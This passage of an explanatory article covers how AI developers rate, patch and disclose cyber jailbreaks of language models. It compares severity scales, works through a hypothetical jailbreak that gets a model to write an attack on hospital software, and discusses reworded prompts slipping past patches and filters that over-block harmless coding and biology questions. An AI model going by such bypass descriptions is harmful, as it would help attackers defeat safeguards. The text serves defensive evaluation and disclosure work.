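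The alternatives should also be comparable in practice. A model that reports the right flaw along with 50 imaginary ones isn't an equal substitute, because an expert has to sort through the list.

### Two scales for rating severity

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a rating scale it developed with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

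The Frontier Model Forum has since released version 1.0 of its own scale. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, the Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the scale covers cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but had no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. Both scales score four properties of a jailbreak, under slightly different names.

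| Property | What raises it on Anthropic's scale | Forum score of 0 | Forum score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Taking the attacker further beyond existing tools | No better than existing tools | Similar to a model without safeguards |
| Breadth, or scope | Working on more targets and kinds of attack | One fixed action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
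| Ease of weaponization, or deployment | Needing less effort and less skill with language models | A knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | Being easier to obtain | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level, but a jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is CJS-0 whatever its other properties. Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another unfixed weakness. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the company's examples. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour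 across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while one that produces a harmless database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

The Forum groups capability gain and scope as severity, and the two kinds of ease as likelihood. It adds the scores to get a final rating between low and critical, and the capability gain score sets both a minimum and a maximum for that rating. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that platforms should handle it under their ordinary policies and security ratings. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

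### One case under each scale

Suppose a tester with a privileged account works for months and finds a prompt that gets past a model's filter. Given this prompt, the model finds one particular flaw in software used by thousands of hospitals and writes a working attack, just as it would without safeguards. No other tool can do this. The prompt doesn't work for any other flaw. A novice who had the prompt could launch the attack with a single message, but the tester has told only the provider about it.

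The table shows the scores for this hypothetical jailbreak at three points in time: when the tester reports it, after someone publishes the prompt, and after free tools can find and exploit the same flaw. "Top" means the highest score for that property.

| Score | When reported | After publication | After free tools catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: capability gain | 4 (top) | 4 (top) | 0 |
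| Anthropic: breadth | 0 | 0 | Not scored |
| Anthropic: ease of weaponization | Top | Top | Not scored |
| Anthropic: discoverability | 0 | Top | Not scored |
| Forum: capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Forum: scope | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forum: ease of deployment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Forum: ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Forum: sum | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Publication makes the jailbreak more serious on both scales. Assessors using Anthropic's scale could also have raised the first rating, because that scale lists a new and critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

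Once free tools offer the same capability, the jailbreak's rating falls to CJS-0, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. The Forum's scores add up to 6 both before and after, so a rating based on the sum alone would be the same for a unique attack on hospitals and for one that anybody could launch anyway. Capability gain therefore has to cap the final rating.

Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0.

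A moving baseline keeps providers from working on jailbreaks that no longer help attackers. But when the baseline moves because a rival releases a poorly guarded model, jailbreaks of every other provider's models get lower ratings, even though the hospitals in the example are in more danger than before. A provider should therefore date each rating, list the tools it used for comparison, and re-rate unfixed jailbreaks when an important model comes out.

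If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's jailbreak added no capability and would be rated CJS-0. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and drafted the scale after the suspension, so this rating wouldn't have been the independent judgement that was missing in June.

A jailbreak score from the bounty company 0DIN has no baseline at all. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula as

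score = 10 × (0.25*v* + 0.15*m* + 0.3*t* + 0.3*q*),

where *v* is the share of tested vendors affected, *m* is the share of models, *t* is the share of subjects to which the technique can be adapted and *q* is the quality of the answers. If the hospital jailbreak worked on one of ten models, from one of five vendors, and produced perfect answers, it would score 3.65. If it later worked on all ten, it would score 7. Anthropic's capability gain could fall at the same time, because the attacker would have nine other models to choose from. 0DIN's score is more useful for deciding how many companies to warn, and Anthropic's for deciding how much one company's patch would achieve.

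### What a severity score leaves out

Both scales borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber warns against repeating the mistakes organisations made with CVSS. For years US federal agencies set repair deadlines mainly by CVSS score, even though research found that severity alone was no better a guide to risk than picking flaws at random. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced that approach with one that considers, among other things, whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed.

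The four properties don't cover whether anyone is already using a jailbreak or what the model is connected to. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same technique is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. A provider can treat the severity score as one input and fix a medium-severity jailbreak that is in active use before a high-severity one that only its reporter knows about.

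Resilient Cyber also argues that companies shouldn't own the scale used to rate their models, and that an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit for software security, would be better. Its author has a stake in this as a founding member of an OWASP project on scoring AI vulnerabilities, but a company that owns the scale still has a conflict of interest.

### Choosing and testing a patch

Blocking the reported prompt is quickest, but rewording the prompt usually gets around the block. Lowering the classifier's threshold is also quick and covers more variants, but adds false refusals. Retraining the classifier on the technique takes longer but can separate harmful requests from harmless ones more precisely. A provider can use the first two as temporary measures while it retrains the classifier.

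Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5, which it says blocks Amazon's specific technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company didn't say how many attempts the figure covers. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 300 attempts without a bypass to be reasonably confident that the true block rate was above 99%.

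The figure is also weak evidence of how well the patch blocks variants of the reported prompt. If a patch blocks 99% of attempts with the reported wording and half of those with new wordings, an attacker who rewords the prompt will need two tries on average. The test set should therefore contain variants that the developers kept out of the training data, preferably written by people who didn't build the patch.

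The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber says that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's account doesn't support that claim.

Tests on harmless traffic have to be large. Suppose a patch doubles the false-refusal rate from 0.05% to 0.1%. A sample of 10,000 harmless requests would contain about five false refusals before the patch and ten after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of a million would contain about 500 before and 1,000 after, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The provider should also count false refusals separately for the kind of harmless work that most resembles the jailbreak.

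For Fable 5, that work was programming. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. The company's list of benign uses includes debugging and fixing simple or already known vulnerabilities, so by its own definition these blocks are errors. They are also hard to avoid because Amazon's technique worked by resembling such requests.

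How quickly a provider can patch a jailbreak is disputed. Google has argued that programmes for reporting jailbreaks aren't the right solution because the fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply, without giving success rates, that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. In principle, a provider could have a model turn a few examples into thousands of variants, then train the classifier on those variants and on similar harmless requests.

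The evidence for quick patches is encouraging but thin. The consistency training described earlier used only 100 pairs of requests, but it was tested on the same kind of rewriting it was trained on. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within 18 days of the export controls, a period that also included government talks and review. That speed is evidence against the claim that every fix takes long-term effort. Neither case shows how well a quick patch works once attackers try to get around it.

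### What one narrow jailbreak cost

Anthropic classes jailbreaks as minor, narrow harmful or universal. Minor ones work only on requests inside the safety margin. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor and knew of no universal one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* later reported that FAR.AI's tests had found no universal jailbreak either. Even so, one of the minor jailbreaks led to all users losing access to Anthropic's newest models.

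Anthropic hasn't published what the suspension cost. Suppose a suspended model earns $5 million a day and customers move 40% of that spending to the company's other models. Over 19 days, the company would lose $57 million. The fix priced earlier at $2.7 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the annual chance of such a suspension by about 5 percentage points, even if the jailbreak never hurt anyone.

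The case shows that a provider's loss can depend much more on how a government reacts than on what an attacker gains. A wide safety margin doesn't prevent such a loss and may make it more likely. When a provider prohibits more harmless requests, there are more ways to get a prohibited answer that does no damage, and an outsider may not be able to tell these bypasses from dangerous ones.

This single case doesn't show how much a narrow jailbreak usually costs. Much of the loss came from the form of the order and from Anthropic's inability to check nationality. A company that already knew its customers' nationalities might have kept most of them, and an order to patch the model within a week would have cost far less. One case also isn't enough to separate the effect of Amazon's report from that of officials' existing worries about models as capable as Mythos. Nobody has published evidence of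 attackers using the technique, so it's unclear whether the suspension prevented any attacks.

Techzine reports that OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6, and suggests that the Fable 5 affair had alarmed the company. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for independent testing and monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it says it will start temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

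### Reporting and disclosure

A provider can respond only to reports that reach the right people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the companies' channels in August 2026.

| Company and subject | Channel | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Open programme on the bounty platform HackerOne | No payment and no confidentiality agreement; researchers can publish after agreeing the timing and can tell other affected companies |
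| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty programme by application | No disclosure without consent, even of fixed jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, weapons | Bounty programme by application | Confidentiality covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form | No guarantee of action and no way to describe the method |
| Grok's developer | Email address | Bounty programme excludes jailbreaks |
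| Meta | None named | Vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |

The best terms apply to cyber, the area where the government had just punished Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave take this as a sign that companies respond more to outside pressure than to the size of the risk, since a biological jailbreak could do at least as much harm.

A reporting address only helps if someone acts on the reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed Grok's developer about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has contacts at most large developers but still finds that they dispute the severity of jailbreaks and set their own timetables for repairs. Both men have a professional interest in better reporting channels, but the companies' published terms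 support most of what they say about access and confidentiality.

Fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. Liability gives a provider more reason to fix jailbreaks, but it can also discourage the provider from finding out about them. A legal duty to acknowledge and investigate reports would make that avoidance less attractive.

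Some secrecy is necessary because publishing a jailbreak before the company fixes it helps attackers. Software companies and researchers settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The researcher gives the company a few months to fix the flaw before publishing, but can warn other affected parties privately in the meantime. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for reporting weapons-related jailbreaks set no date when secrecy ends. Their terms are also unclear on whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness.

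Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to cover full prompts and harmful answers, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want companies to publish their grading rubrics, let an independent expert hear appeals and accept reports all year. For the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse that would grade each report, notify every affected company at the same time and publish how long each took to fix the problem. Publishing repair times would be particularly useful because, in Majumdar and Chavan's model, slow repair has a large effect on how much attackers gain.

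The clearinghouse has precedents. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988, and in July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the center's process. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also share information about jailbreaks under an agreement. A clearinghouse would hold a valuable collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need excellent security. It would also depend on companies agreeing to take part.

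### Retuning the filter

A patch made in a hurry will usually block too much, so the provider should plan to revise it. The clearest example is Fable 5's biology classifier, which is unrelated to Amazon's report. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

On 7 August, about two months after launch, Anthropic made the 85% cut in biology blocks mentioned earlier, as measured in its own tests. If 90 of every 100 biology questions had gone to a weaker model at launch, about 14 would after the change. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork should benefit most. Fable 5 still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Anthropic doesn't yet consider it usable for professional biology research or drug development.

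The 85% figure measures only one side of the trade-off. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research questions, but it gave no miss rate from before or after the change. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk. A provider that loosens a filter can check whether it now misses more attacks by rerunning its stored ones, including every jailbreak it has already fixed, because a request that an earlier patch blocked may now get through.
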